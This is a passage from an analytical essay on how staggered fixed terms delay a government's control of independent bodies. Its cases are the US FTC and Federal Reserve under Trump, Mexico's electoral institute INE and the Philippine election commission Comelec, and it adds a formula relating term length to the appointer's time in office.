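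In March Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed this only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, and he alleged none of these. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The dismissals probably gained him little time, because he was already close to a majority. Their larger effect was to remove the members who might have dissented.

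Slaughter sued, relying on the 1935 case *Humphrey's Executor*. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, because their views differed. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress could protect commissioners from such dismissals because their work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Humphrey had died by then, and his estate received his unpaid salary. Congress later created many more commissions, believing their members were protected.

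The Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the FTC exercises executive power and that the President must be able to remove anyone who does so on his behalf. The Court found only the protection against dismissal unconstitutional, so the FTC's seven-year staggered terms are still in the statute. But an incoming president can now dismiss every opponent on his first day, which gives any remaining members of his own party a majority of the occupied seats.

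The president still needs enough members for a commission to act. In 2007 the Consumer Product Safety Commission could not issue new rules because one of its three seats was vacant. A president who wants a commission to be inactive can now dismiss members and not replace them. Fixed terms still limit how long his own appointees can serve without a new nomination, but they no longer delay him in taking control of a commission.

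The ruling reaches far beyond the FTC. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump had already dismissed Democratic members of agencies that handle workplace discrimination and unsafe products. Roberts left open some exceptions, including bodies that exercise no executive power, certain specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and the Federal Reserve.

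### Whom the voters can blame

The argument for presidential control rests partly on the constitution's text, which gives the executive power to one President and makes him responsible for carrying out the laws, and partly on accountability through elections. The FTC enforces about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, investigates companies and has obtained penalties, some in the billions of dollars. If voters dislike how it does this, they can replace the president but not the commissioners. Roberts argued that when power is spread among people the president cannot remove, the public does not know whom to blame.

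Roberts also denied that such agencies are free from politics. He argued that protecting them from the President mostly makes them more dependent on Congress, quoting a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the three dissenting justices. The evidence on appointments partly supports him. If opposition senators can hold up nominations until they get the commissioners they want, those commissioners are hardly independent of the senators' party, though they are independent of the President.

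Devins and Lewis think that politics explains agencies' independence better than the traditional case for it does. That case is that regulation is complicated and that experts with long terms will handle it better when no politician can dismiss them. Congress tends to protect agencies when it distrusts the president. In 1971 Richard Nixon proposed to put consumer safety under a government department. Democrats in Congress, worried about his ties to business, instead set up a separate commission with staggered seven-year terms. Presidents sometimes accept such limits because they choose the first commissioners, whose terms run into the next presidency.

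Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the old rule when it built these agencies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor added in dissent that independence was central to Congress's decision to create them, and that removing it leaves an executive branch Congress never planned. This seems the strongest objection, because it holds even if the majority is right about the Constitution. Congress gave the agencies wide powers on the understanding that no single president would control them, and the Court has kept the powers but removed that condition. Roberts replied that whether Congress would have preferred no agency was a question for another case. Congress could take back some of the powers, but it would need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

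### Seven seats at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors has seven members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. Congress first gave them ten-year terms, then lengthened them to fourteen in 1935. One term ends on 31 January of every even-numbered year. A president who starts with no appointees on the board would need six to eight years to appoint four, longer than one presidential term. The study of twelve commissions excluded the Federal Reserve, but Devins and Lewis note that including it would have added two cases in which the president failed to get a party majority, under Kennedy and Nixon.

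Trump began his second term in January 2025 with two appointees from his first, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller, still on the Federal Reserve Board. Neither of their terms was due to end before he left office.

| Term ends in January | Governor in November 2026 | President who appointed them to this term |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Jerome Powell | Obama |
| 2030 | Christopher Waller | Trump |
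| 2032 | Michael Barr | Biden |
| 2034 | Michelle Bowman | Trump |
| 2036 | Philip Jefferson | Biden |
| 2038 | Lisa Cook | Biden |
| 2040 | Kevin Warsh | Trump |

A president with two secure seats needs two more vacancies, which take two to four years to arise, depending on when in the cycle he takes office. For Trump, the third seat was due to open in January 2026 and the fourth in January 2028, 36 months after he took office.

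Trump's third appointment came early. Adriana Kugler, a Biden appointee, resigned in August 2025, less than six months before her term ended, and Trump replaced her with Stephen Miran, the chair of his Council of Economic Advisers. Fox Business' *Trump Fed nominee vows independence, unpaid leave from White House* (2025) reports that Miran told senators he would take unpaid leave from the White House instead of resigning, because he was joining the board for only a little over four months. His term was so short because the Federal Reserve's remainder rule limited him to what was left of Kugler's. Her resignation therefore brought forward Trump's third appointment by a few months and did not change the date of the fourth.

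In May 2026 Warsh succeeded Powell as chair and took Miran's seat. This gave Trump a new chair but not another vote, because he had also appointed Miran.

Powell stayed on as an ordinary governor. The two chairs before him, Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, each left the board when they stopped being chair, with about six years left in their terms as governor. If Powell had done the same, Trump would have had his fourth vacancy after 16 months, with a Republican Senate to confirm his choice. By staying, Powell could keep Trump from filling the seat for another 20 months.

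His case also shows the limits of the party measure. Powell is a Republican, so when Miran arrived in September 2025 the board had four Republicans and Trump technically had a party majority, after only eight months. He gained little from it, because he had been in conflict with Powell ever since making him chair in his first term. Newsmax's *Fed's Lisa Cook Pledges to Keep Serving the Public* (2025) counted three Trump appointees and left Powell out, which describes the balance on the board better. A president can usually rely on his party on the regulatory commissions, but on the central bank he seems to need people he chose for the purpose, and even they may not side with him.

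Trump's appointees voted against his wishes in September 2026, when the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, chaired by Warsh, unanimously raised interest rates although Trump had been demanding cuts (Boston 25 News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*). The analyst Krishna Guha thinks Trump blames the increase on a hostile board that has limited Warsh's choices (The Straits Times, *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*). The board may have limited them, since a new chair may prefer joining a majority to being outvoted. But Trump's other appointees did not have to vote for the increase, and any one of them could have dissented at little risk.

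The committee that sets interest rates has twelve votes, seven for the board's governors and five for presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks. A U.S. president who has appointed four governors has therefore chosen only a third of the voters. He can gain more influence indirectly, because the board must approve the regional presidents. Their five-year terms all end on the last day of February in years ending in 1 and 6. A majority of the board would therefore have given Trump much more influence over the committee just before the end of February 2026 than just after it.

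### The attempt to open Lisa Cook's seat

On 25 August 2025, seven months into his term, Trump announced that he was dismissing Cook. He cited allegations, which she denies, that she had made false statements in mortgage applications before she joined the board. No president had tried to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve before. Cook's term runs to 2038, so her seat would not normally have opened while Trump was in office.

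If Cook's dismissal had taken effect at once and the Senate had acted quickly, Trump could have had four appointees on the board, including Miran, by the autumn of 2025, in time for the decisions on the regional presidents. But Cook sued, and the lower courts let her keep her seat while the case continued.

The Supreme Court did the same by five votes to four on 29 June 2026, the day it decided Slaughter's case. Roberts wrote both majority opinions, and only he and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority both times. *Trump v. Cook* (2026) rests on the narrow ground that Trump had not given Cook proper notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. Roberts did not decide whether the allegations would justify removing her.

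The Supreme Court rejected three government arguments that would have made Federal Reserve governors' fourteen-year terms worth little. The government claimed that courts could not review a president's reasons for dismissing a governor, that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness justified dismissal, and that a dismissed governor could not stay in office while she sued. The Court concluded that accepting any one of these arguments would let presidents dismiss governors at will.

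Whether officials could stay in office during their lawsuits mattered most for how long their terms protected the institution. Slaughter, like Cook, had won in the lower court, but the Supreme Court suspended the order reinstating her while it considered her case. Cook kept voting while her own case was pending. A commissioner who wins after two years out of office may recover her lost salary, as Humphrey's estate did, but by then the president has had a more favourable board for two years.

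The Court took a position between the two sides on what counts as a valid cause. Cook wanted to limit it to ineligibility for the job and a few kinds of misconduct or poor performance in office. Roberts thought this too narrow but set what he called a substantial threshold. Whether alleged misconduct meets that threshold depends partly on how serious it is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Courts must ask whether the misconduct shows unfitness for the post or whether the President merely wants a more congenial replacement. Otherwise the President could use almost any past mistake as a pretext, and governors would have that in mind whenever they voted.

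It is not obvious why this reasoning should protect the Federal Reserve but not the FTC, since fear of dismissal can influence an FTC commissioner too. Roberts relied on history to distinguish them. Congress founded the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and presidents controlled neither. The President appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton had warned that the mere suspicion of government control would damage a national bank's credit, and Roberts saw the Federal Reserve as continuing that tradition. A new federal board could not rely on such a history, however good the reasons for making it independent.

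There is still a serious case for more presidential control of the Federal Reserve. In 2024 Miran co-wrote a paper that called the bank's independence an outdated "shibboleth" and proposed shorter terms for governors to give presidents more influence. Mena (2025), in *Trump's Fed pick grilled over his ability to distance himself*, reports that Miran later told senators that the paper was only a set of reform proposals and that democratic oversight was important. Roberts's argument about blame in Slaughter's case also applies to interest rates, since a voter who loses a job after a rate increase cannot vote out a governor. But cheap credit before an election tempts a president more than most FTC decisions do. This supports delaying a president's control over the board, though it does not show that fourteen years is the right length for a term.

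In a footnote to the ruling, the Court said Trump could try again if he gave Cook notice and an opportunity to respond. In October 2026 he set up a committee of three of his appointees and called her to a closed hearing at the White House on 5 November, two days after the congressional elections. Shortly before that date, the White House postponed the hearing until December (Reuters, *White House hearing on Fed's Cook delayed to December, Hassett says*, 2026). Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser and a member of the committee, then indicated that it would take place on 14 December (Saphir, Erickson and Hunnicutt, *Lawyer for Fed's Cook seeks clarity ahead of any White House hearing*).

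On 17 November Cook's lawyers announced that she would not take part in the White House hearing, because they considered the process unfair and its outcome already decided. Two weeks earlier, officials had warned her that the committee might draw conclusions against her if she didn't attend (Los Angeles Times, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). Her lawyers objected in particular to Hassett's role because he had already criticised her in public (CBS News, *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*). Cook was still a governor, and Trump remained one appointee short of a majority.

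### A Senate that can refuse

The elections of 3 November affected Trump's prospects on the board more than the delay to the hearing did. The Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Until then the Republican Senate can confirm Trump's nominees, but after that he will need the consent of a Democratic Senate to fill a seat. Elizabeth Warren, who is due to chair the committee that handles Federal Reserve nominations, has called Warsh a "sock puppet" of the administration, and only one Democratic senator voted to confirm him.

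| Event that would open a fourth seat | Date | Months after Trump took office | Senate at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook's first dismissal takes effect | August 2025 | 7 | Republican |
| Powell leaves when he stops being chair | May 2026 | 16 | Republican |
| Trump dismisses Cook after the December hearing | 14 December 2026 at the earliest | 23 | Republican for 20 more days |
| Powell's term ends | January 2028 | 36 | Democratic |

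These dates do not include the time the Senate needs to confirm a successor. If Trump dismissed Cook on the day of the hearing, the outgoing Senate would have less than three weeks to do so, and Cook would almost certainly again ask a court to keep her in office.

Even the vacancy of January 2028 may not help Trump. The law lets board members stay after their terms expire, so if the Senate rejected every nominee, Powell could remain past the end of Trump's presidency in January 2029. Trump might then leave office without having appointed a majority of the board. The staggered terms would have caused the first three years of that delay, and the election result the rest.

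Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, concludes that the effort to replace the other side's governors "now looks dead in the water." That is probably right about new appointments, but Trump's appointees could become a majority without any. If Cook left and the Senate refused to replace her, the board would have three Trump appointees and three other governors. If Powell left as well, Trump's appointees would be three of the five remaining governors and could win any vote decided by a majority of those sitting.

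### How long governors really stay

The board has been less stable than its fourteen-year terms suggest. Irwin notes that in recent decades governors have usually left well before their terms expired, especially after serving as chair or vice chair. When Warsh first served on the board, he resigned in 2011 with almost seven years of his term left.

The two most recent terms to end illustrate the turnover. Yellen began the term that ended in January 2024 and served a little over seven years of it. The seat was then empty for more than four years, until Cook filled it for the last twenty months. She had to be confirmed again for the full term she holds now. Lael Brainard served almost nine years of the term that ended in January 2026, followed by Kugler for about two years and Miran for the remaining months.

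None of these people came close to serving a full fourteen-year term. When members leave early, control of a board changes faster than its schedule implies. To account for this, the formula for the time to majority can use the average time members actually serve instead of the legal term.

| Average time served | One vacancy every | Time for a president starting with none to appoint four of seven |
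|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 2 years | 6 to 8 years |
| 10 years | 17 months | 4.3 to 5.7 years |
| 7 years | 1 year | 3 to 4 years |
| 5 years | 9 months | 2.1 to 2.9 years |

If Federal Reserve governors serve seven years on average instead of their full fourteen-year terms, half of the intended delay is lost. A president could then appoint a majority in one four-year term, which full terms should prevent. Lengthening the terms would not help much if governors still left after seven years.

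The calculation assumes that members leave at regular intervals, whoever is president. In practice, they can choose when to leave. A governor who leaves under a friendly president lets that president, rather than one from the other side, pick a successor for the rest of the term. Barr stepped down as the board's vice chair for supervision in early 2025, shortly after Trump took office, but kept his seat as a governor. Powell also stayed on as a governor when he stopped being chair. Kugler did leave under Trump, but only a few months of her term remained.

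This makes the schedule depend on how much individual members will put up with. They have to turn down better-paid work, and Cook has also faced a criminal investigation. Irwin suggests that Powell, Barr and Jefferson may now feel freer to leave, because a Democratic Senate would block any successor who did not respect the central bank's independence. One of them could probably leave without changing control of the board, as long as Cook stays. If two of them left and the Senate confirmed nobody, Trump's three appointees would outnumber the other two governors.

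## Two election commissions: Mexico's INE and the Philippine Comelec

Election commissions run the elections that decide who will appoint their next members. A party that controls a commission may find it easier to keep making those appointments, so delaying capture by an extra year or two could matter more here than at a central bank.

Mexico and the Philippines both give election commissioners long, staggered terms and elect presidents for six years, but they fill commission seats differently. In Mexico two thirds of the deputies must agree on each member, while in the Philippines the president chooses members and a panel of legislators confirms them. By the May 2022 election, President Rodrigo Duterte had chosen all seven Philippine commissioners. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Mexico left office in 2024 without having chosen a majority, although eight of the eleven seats had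 come up for appointment during his presidency.

### Two batches per presidency

The National Electoral Institute (INE) runs Mexico's federal elections. Its council consists of a president and ten councillors. Gaceta Parlamentaria's *Acuerdo de la Junta de Coordinación Política* (2026), the Chamber of Deputies' call for candidates, quotes the rules in Article 41 of the constitution. Members serve nine years, cannot be re-elected, and need the votes of two thirds of the deputies present.

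The Chamber chose all eleven members in April 2014, when the Institute was new, so some had to serve short first terms. According to INE (2023), the first president, Lorenzo Córdova, and three councillors received full nine-year terms. Three others left in 2017 and four in 2020, and seats have fallen vacant in batches every three years since.

| Batch | Seats | Members | How the Chamber chose them | Terms end |
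|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | Dania Ravel, Jaime Rivera, Claudia Zavala | Two-thirds vote | 2026 |
| 2020 | 4 | Norma Irene de la Cruz, Uuc-kib Espadas, Martín Faz, Carla Humphrey | Two-thirds vote | 2029 |
| 2023 | 4 | Guadalupe Taddei (president), Arturo Castillo, Rita Bell López, Jorge Montaño | Lottery | 2032 |
| 2026 | 3 | Arturo Chávez, Blanca Cruz, Frida Gómez | Two-thirds vote, governing coalition alone | 2035 |

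If the eleven terms were evenly staggered, a government starting with no members would wait 49 to 59 months for a majority of six. With batches, the wait could be 36 to 72 months, because any two consecutive batches fill at least seven seats and a government may take office just before or just after a batch.

In practice, the wait for a majority hardly varies. A six-year presidency covers two of the three-year intervals, so one batch of seats opens in each president's second year in office and another in the fifth. If presidents could fill the seats alone, each would have a majority on the council before the election of a successor. López Obrador, who took office on 1 December 2018, would have gained one in April 2023, after 52 months.

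However, the deputies who appoint the councillors serve only three years, so each Chamber normally fills one batch of seats. A party needs two thirds of the deputies in two consecutive Chambers to choose six councillors without other parties' votes.

### Drawing lots in 2023

López Obrador's coalition had a majority of the deputies in 2023 but not two thirds, and the parties could not agree on who should fill the four seats that came up that spring. The constitution provides for such a deadlock. A committee first picks five finalists for each vacancy. The Chamber's political coordination board, where the party leaders sit, then tries to negotiate a proposal that can win two thirds. If the board misses its deadline or the vote fails, the Chamber draws the winners by lot from the finalists. If the Chamber fails to do so, the Supreme Court draws them in a public session.

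The Chamber held the first such draw in the early hours of 31 March 2023, three days before the outgoing members' terms ended. Palco Quintanarroense's *Histórica designación de la primera presidenta del INE y tres consejeros más* reports that the draw eliminated several finalists whom critics considered close to López Obrador's movement, including Bertha Alcalde Luján.

López Obrador's coalition took part in filling eight seats, four by vote in 2020 and four by lot in 2023. Even if all four councillors chosen in 2020 are counted as the government's own, the least favourable assumption, the coalition was still two seats short of a majority on the council. If a simple majority of deputies had been enough to appoint councillors, the coalition could have chosen all eight.

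A lottery also gives ruling parties less reason to let the two-thirds vote fail than the lower second threshold Montenegro considered would. If three of the five finalists for each of four seats were government favourites, a draw would give the government 2.4 seats on average, and all four only about 13% of the time.

Those odds depend on the committee that writes the lists. The coordination board names three of its five members, and the National Human Rights Commission names the other two. If a government can get the committee to shortlist only its friends, neither the draw nor the two-thirds vote offers any protection, because both select from the same lists. Anyone copying the Mexican rule would need to take at least as much care over the committee as over the vote.

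Others doubt the quality of members picked by lottery. In November 2026 four former heads of the INE and its predecessor, including Córdova, suggested changing the council's membership, possibly through resignations. La Razón's *Sin consenso en Cámara, Consejo perfila decidir sobre un interinato* (2026) reports that they questioned whether members chosen by lot should stay. Humphrey, who was chosen by vote, called the idea "absolutely irresponsible" so close to the 2027 elections. A lottery can pass over the best finalist, but the committee is supposed to have removed unsuitable candidates beforehand, so a poor selection also suggests a weak shortlist.

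### A coalition with two thirds

In the 2024 elections López Obrador's party, Morena, and its two allies won 364 of the 500 seats in the Chamber, enough to choose INE councillors without the opposition and, if the Senate and the states agreed, to amend the constitution. Claudia Sheinbaum, also of Morena, became president that October.

The next three INE council seats came up in April 2026. The three governing parties elected their candidates with 334 votes, and the opposition parties cast 127 against, according to Excélsior's *Ya hay nuevos consejeros del INE*. These were the first seats the coalition filled on its own, about 19 months after Sheinbaum took office.

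Of the three, Cruz had headed the electoral institute of the state of Puebla and Gómez had been an electoral councillor in Tamaulipas, but Excélsior could find no direct electoral experience for Chávez. He had advised Sheinbaum in two of her earlier posts and ran the state printing company, whose work includes ballot papers. He scored 99 out of 100 in the selection exam, a result that many politicians and journalists questioned. But the coalition passed over two other candidates with a reputation for supporting the government, including Bernardo Valle, who had helped draft Sheinbaum's electoral reform.

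According to lawyers, the rules for choosing councillors, a two-thirds vote and a lottery, had not changed by late November 2026. The coalition had little need to change them because by 2026 Mexico's opposition no longer held more than a third of the seats, the share needed to block a two-thirds vote.

The Chamber issued its call for candidates only 16 days before three members' terms ended on 4 April. Their successors' terms began on 22 April, so the seats were empty for about two and a half weeks. Because the new terms run for a full nine years from that date, they will also end that much later. The delay is harmless this time, but nothing in the arrangement corrects it.

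### How the INE affects who has two thirds

Mexican voters elect 300 deputies in districts, and the INE distributes 200 more seats among the party lists. Under the constitution, a party's share of the seats may not exceed its share of the vote by more than eight percentage points, unless it wins the extra seats in the districts.

In 2024 the three governing parties together won 54.71% of the vote and 72.8% of the seats. This was possible because the INE applied the eight-point limit to each party separately. If the INE had applied it to the coalition as a whole, the coalition would have held about 63% of the seats, less than two thirds. It would then have needed opposition votes, or a lottery, to fill the INE seats of 2026.

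On 30 November 2026 the council voted nine to one to keep the same method for the June 2027 elections. Opposition legislators occupied the chamber in protest, and the councillors finished the session by video call. The leader of the conservative opposition party PAN complained that Morena had registered its own candidates under its allies' names. He said one ally was credited with 34 district victories although it would not have won any by itself, and several of the deputies elected this way later joined Morena's group. Castillo proposed a rule to prevent this by checking which party a candidate really belonged to. La Razón's *Refrendan en INE reglas para repartir pluris en medio de revuelta opositora* (2026) reports that his colleagues rejected it by eight votes to two.

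Faz suggested limiting a party's share of the seats to 1.08 times its share of the vote, instead of eight points above it. A party with 40% of the vote could then hold at most 43.2% of the seats, rather than 48%. The council rejected that as well.

The majority had a respectable argument, since the constitution refers to parties, not coalitions. De la Cruz and Espadas said that anyone who wanted a different rule should ask Congress, not the INE, to change it. According to ABC Color's *Sheinbaum defiende las reglas electorales para 2027* (2026), Sheinbaum's legal adviser added that the same criteria had applied since 2009. The opposition parties had approved the reforms behind those criteria. But the limit has little effect when parties can avoid it by swapping labels.

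At least six of the nine votes for keeping the method came from the batches of 2020 and 2023, because the 2026 batch has only three members. The result would have been the same if the coalition had appointed nobody in April, so opponents cannot fairly blame the new councillors for it. The decision also shows that delaying appointments may achieve little when members the government did not choose read the law as the government does. Castillo, who argued hardest for a stricter rule, was selected by lottery.

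### A lottery that nobody has to start

Taddei resigned as president of the INE on 26 October 2026, after allegations of irregularities in the Institute's hiring and contracts. Her successor will serve only the rest of her term, which ends in 2032, according to Uno TV's *Taddei presenta su renuncia al INE ante la Cámara de Diputados* (2026). In the meantime, the other ten councillors agreed that Cruz, one of the three elected in April, should preside.

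The governing coalition had about 365 deputies in November, more than the 334 it would have needed to elect a new president with every deputy present. Yet by 3 December it had not issued the call for candidates. Ricardo Monreal, who leads Morena's deputies and chairs the coordination board, admitted that the deadline had passed and thought the appointment might come at the end of January 2027. He said he wanted to wait for the electoral tribunal to rule on PAN's case, which sought to force the Chamber to act. He also wanted an agreement with the opposition, so that the new president would not seem imposed by the coalition. Some of his deputies would have preferred to go ahead without an agreement.

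Elías Lixa, PAN's leader in the Chamber, suspects that Morena wants to keep the provisional president in place until after the 2027 elections, a charge he repeats in La Razón's *Alistan nueva demanda para exigir convocatoria* (2026). Javier Laynez, a retired Supreme Court judge, argued that the constitution treats a two-thirds majority as its form of consensus, that the votes exist, and that using a rule for temporary absences to avoid a required appointment would be a fraud on the constitution. La Razón's *Atorón para relevo en el INE empuja una definición* (2026) reports both positions.

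Monreal's explanation may well be sincere, since a president elected over the opposition's objections would start with little authority. But his side loses very little by waiting as long as a councillor it elected is in the chair.

The Chamber can delay filling a vacant seat by not issuing a call for candidates. The fallback lottery begins when a deadline expires, and the Chamber sets that deadline in the call. Without a call, there is no deadline and no list of finalists for the Supreme Court to draw from. Article 41 would have been harder to sidestep if the deadline had been counted from the day the seat fell vacant.

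### Seven-year terms and a six-year president

The Philippine Commission on Elections, or Comelec, has a chair and six commissioners, who serve for at most seven years. Its schedule is in some respects better than Mexico's, because every term ends on 2 February of a fixed year and anyone who replaces a member who leaves early serves only the rest of that member's term.

A Philippine president serves six years, almost as long as Comelec's commissioners, who serve seven. If the commission's seven terms were evenly spaced, one seat would fall vacant each year, and a president would fill six seats and appoint a majority after 36 to 48 months. Vacancies actually come in groups of two or three, so the count is less regular.

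| President's term | Scheduled vacancies | Seats filled by schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2016 (Benigno Aquino) | Two in 2011, two in 2013, three in 2015 | 7 |
| 2016 to 2022 (Rodrigo Duterte) | Two in 2018, two in 2020, three in 2022 | 7 |
| 2022 to 2028 (Ferdinand Marcos Jr.) | Two in 2025, two in 2027 | 4 |
| 2028 to 2034 | Three in 2029, two in 2032, two in 2034 | 7 |

Most presidents in the table can fill the entire commission even if no member leaves early. In 2019, the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism counted the terms due to end and predicted that Duterte would have chosen all seven members by 2022. When this happened, Rappler (2022) compared the situation with 2016, the last year of Aquino's presidency.

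Duterte took office on 30 June 2016. The schedule alone would have given him four commissioners in February 2020, after 43 months.

| Appointment | Months after Duterte took office | Members chosen by Duterte, counting Abas |
|---|---|---|
| Sheriff Abas promoted to chair, November 2017 | 16 | 1 |
| Socorro Inting, April 2018 | 21 | 2 |
| Marlon Casquejo, June 2018 | 23 | 3 |
| Antonio Kho, August 2018 | 25 | **4** |
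| Aimee Ferolino, November 2020 | 52 | 5 |
| Rey Bulay, November 2021 | 64 | 6 |
| Saidamen Pangarungan, George Garcia and Aimee Torrefranca-Neri, March 2022 | 68 | 7 |

Duterte reached four after 25 months because the chair, Andres Bautista, resigned in October 2017 over allegations of unexplained wealth. The resignation gave Duterte two appointments. He promoted Abas, a sitting commissioner, to the chair, then appointed Kho, a member of Duterte's university fraternity, to the seat Abas had left.

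It is debatable whether Abas counts as Duterte's choice, since Aquino first put him on the commission. Without Abas, Duterte's fourth choice was Ferolino, 52 months into his presidency. But a commissioner who hopes to become chair has a reason to please the president, even if he cannot be reappointed. Letting the members elect their own chair would remove that reason.

### Three commissioners and the election they ran

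Three of the seven terms ended on 2 February 2022, three months before the presidential election of 9 May. One of the departing members was Rowena Guanzon, the last commissioner Aquino had chosen.

Guanzon's division of the commission was considering whether to disqualify Marcos, the front-runner, because of a conviction in a tax case. She announced that she would vote to disqualify him and accused Ferolino of delaying the decision until after Guanzon's retirement so that her vote would not count. Two weeks after she left, the division dismissed the cases by two votes to none, according to PCIJ's *Seven Duterte appointees will run May 2022 elections* (2022). The delay, whatever its cause, probably did not change the outcome, because Guanzon would have lost two to one if the other two had voted the same way with her present. But it kept her dissent out of the ruling. A known end date lets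 colleagues wait for a member to leave, and the risk is greatest when terms end just before an election. INE terms, by contrast, expire in batches more than a year before the next federal election.

On 8 March Duterte filled the three vacancies. Pangarungan, a former provincial governor who had headed the government's commission on Muslim Filipinos, became chair. Torrefranca-Neri came from a government department. Garcia was a well-known election lawyer who had represented Marcos, and he promised to stay out of cases involving former clients. Inquirer's *Midnight appointments* (2022), a newspaper editorial, called the three choices midnight appointments, a term critics also apply to the Polish elections of October 2015, and noted that Marcos's running mate was Duterte's daughter.

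Duterte had appointed the three *ad interim*, so they could start work at once, and they ran the May election without having been confirmed. An *ad interim* appointment lapses if Congress adjourns before its Commission on Appointments, the panel of legislators that confirms senior officials, has acted on it. Senator Franklin Drilon said at the time that the commissioners' stay in office "would realistically depend on the new president-elect" (quoted by PCIJ).

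This was a serious fault in the arrangement, because three of the people running the election would serve seven years or lose their posts depending on what the winner wanted. This doesn't mean they favoured anyone. But the long term that should have protected them from political pressure had not yet begun, and for those two months they had less security than an ordinary civil servant.

The Commission on Appointments lacked a quorum on 1 June, its last day to confirm the three Comelec appointees, and Rappler reported that it had bypassed them all. Confirmation would have kept them in their posts until 2029 (Villaruel 2022, *Comelec execs, other Duterte picks end term*). Legislators explained that Marcos, who had won the election, should make the appointments himself, according to BusinessWorld's *Comelec names acting chairperson after CA bypass*. Inting became acting chair.

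The confirming body stopped Duterte from constraining his successor, but it also gave Marcos three seats to fill. If it had confirmed Duterte's choices, Marcos could not have appointed anyone until February 2025, or a majority until February 2027, 55 months into his term. Instead, he could fill three seats at once and two more in February 2025, which would give him a majority after 31 months. He could fill all seven by 2027.

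A defender of the bypass could fairly object that a president with four weeks left should not have made appointments lasting until 2029, but the bypass still let one person choose the whole commission. Legislators could have avoided both outcomes if each of the three seats had required the opposition's consent.

### How long is long enough

These results depend on the length of a member's term compared with the appointer's time in office. Call the member's term $T$ and the appointer's time in office $A$. On an evenly staggered board of $N$ seats where $m$ members decide, the earliest an appointer can have a majority is after $(m-1)\times T/N$ years. To keep one appointer from ever getting there through scheduled vacancies, that has to be longer than $A$, which means

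$$\frac{T}{A} > \frac{N}{m-1}$$

On a commission with seven seats and four votes needed for a decision, members' terms must be more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times as long as the appointer can stay in office to prevent the appointer from filling a majority of seats. For larger boards that decide by simple majority, the ratio is closer to two. A rule of thumb is therefore somewhat more than twice the appointer's maximum time in office.

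Comelec commissioners serve seven years and the president serves six, a ratio of about 1.2. To stop a president from choosing four of the seven commissioners, their terms would have to be longer than fourteen years. Terms of ten and a half years would still let every president appoint a majority, though some only at the very end of their presidency. Few countries would want to keep the same election officials for fourteen years, and the American experience with the Federal Reserve suggests that many officials would leave early.

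The INE's nine-year terms are 1.5 times as long as the president's, a ratio not much better than the Comelec's. They delayed López Obrador because the Chamber of Deputies, rather than the president, appoints the INE's councillors. Their terms are three times as long as the Chamber's, and because appointments require a two-thirds vote, no party could make them alone in 2023.

Staggering works without any agreement between parties, but only for as long as the ratio allows. A supermajority rule has no time limit and can keep a government from choosing a majority through several presidencies, but it stops working once one coalition wins enough seats. Staggering then limits how much that coalition can do before the next election. With its two thirds, Sheinbaum's coalition has been able to elect three councillors and, when it chooses to, a president of the INE, for a total of four of the eleven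 seats. The other two seats it needs for a majority are not due to fall vacant until 2029, after voters have elected a new Chamber on 6 June 2027.

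## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In Mexico, a voting rule kept a president from choosing a majority of the election council, while in the Philippines, a resignation let a president choose a majority early. The table compares these results with the other cases. The formula's figures are based on the assumption that terms end at even intervals, and all times are counted from the day the government took office.

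| Body and government | Seats | Term (years) | Endings | Who appoints | Formula (months) | Observed (months) | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish Tribunal, Law and Justice, 2015 | 15 | 9 | Clustered | Majority of the Sejm | 50 to 58 | 15 | Took three seats that already had judges |
| Polish Tribunal, Tusk's coalition, 2023 | 15 | 9 | Clustered | Majority of the Sejm | 50 to 58 | 33 | The cluster came round again in 2024 |
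| Hungarian Monetary Council, Fidesz, 2010 | 7 | 6 | Four in one month | Parliament, under a new nomination rule | 31 to 41 | 10 | Cluster and rule change together |
| Brazilian rate committee, Lula, 2023 | 9 | 4 | Groups of two or three | President and Senate | 21 to 27 | 24 | The schedule held |
| Twelve US commissions, average | Varies | Varies | Staggered | President and Senate | 24 to 50 for five seats | 26 | Early departures |
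| US Federal Trade Commission, Trump, 2025 | 5 | 7 | Staggered | President and Senate | 34 to 50 | 2, through party members | Dismissals |
| US Federal Reserve Board, Trump, 2025 | 7 | 14 | One every two years | President and Senate | 24 to 48, starting with two | Not reached after 22 | Cook and Powell stayed |
| Mexican INE, López Obrador, 2018 | 11 | 9 | Batches of three or four | Two thirds of deputies, or a lottery | 49 to 59 | Never, in 70 months | He needed opposition votes |
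| Philippine Comelec, Duterte, 2016 | 7 | 7 | Groups of two or three | President and a panel of legislators | 36 to 48 | 25, counting a promoted member | The chair resigned |
| Slovak Constitutional Court, 2019 | 13 | 12 | Nine on one day | President, from parliament's list | 66 to 78 | Two presidents split the nine seats | Parliament produced its list late |

Apart from the American average and Slovakia, the table covers eight cases. In five of them, the government gained control before the formula's lower limit. Lula's wait fell inside the range, López Obrador never got a majority, and Trump is still waiting at the Federal Reserve.

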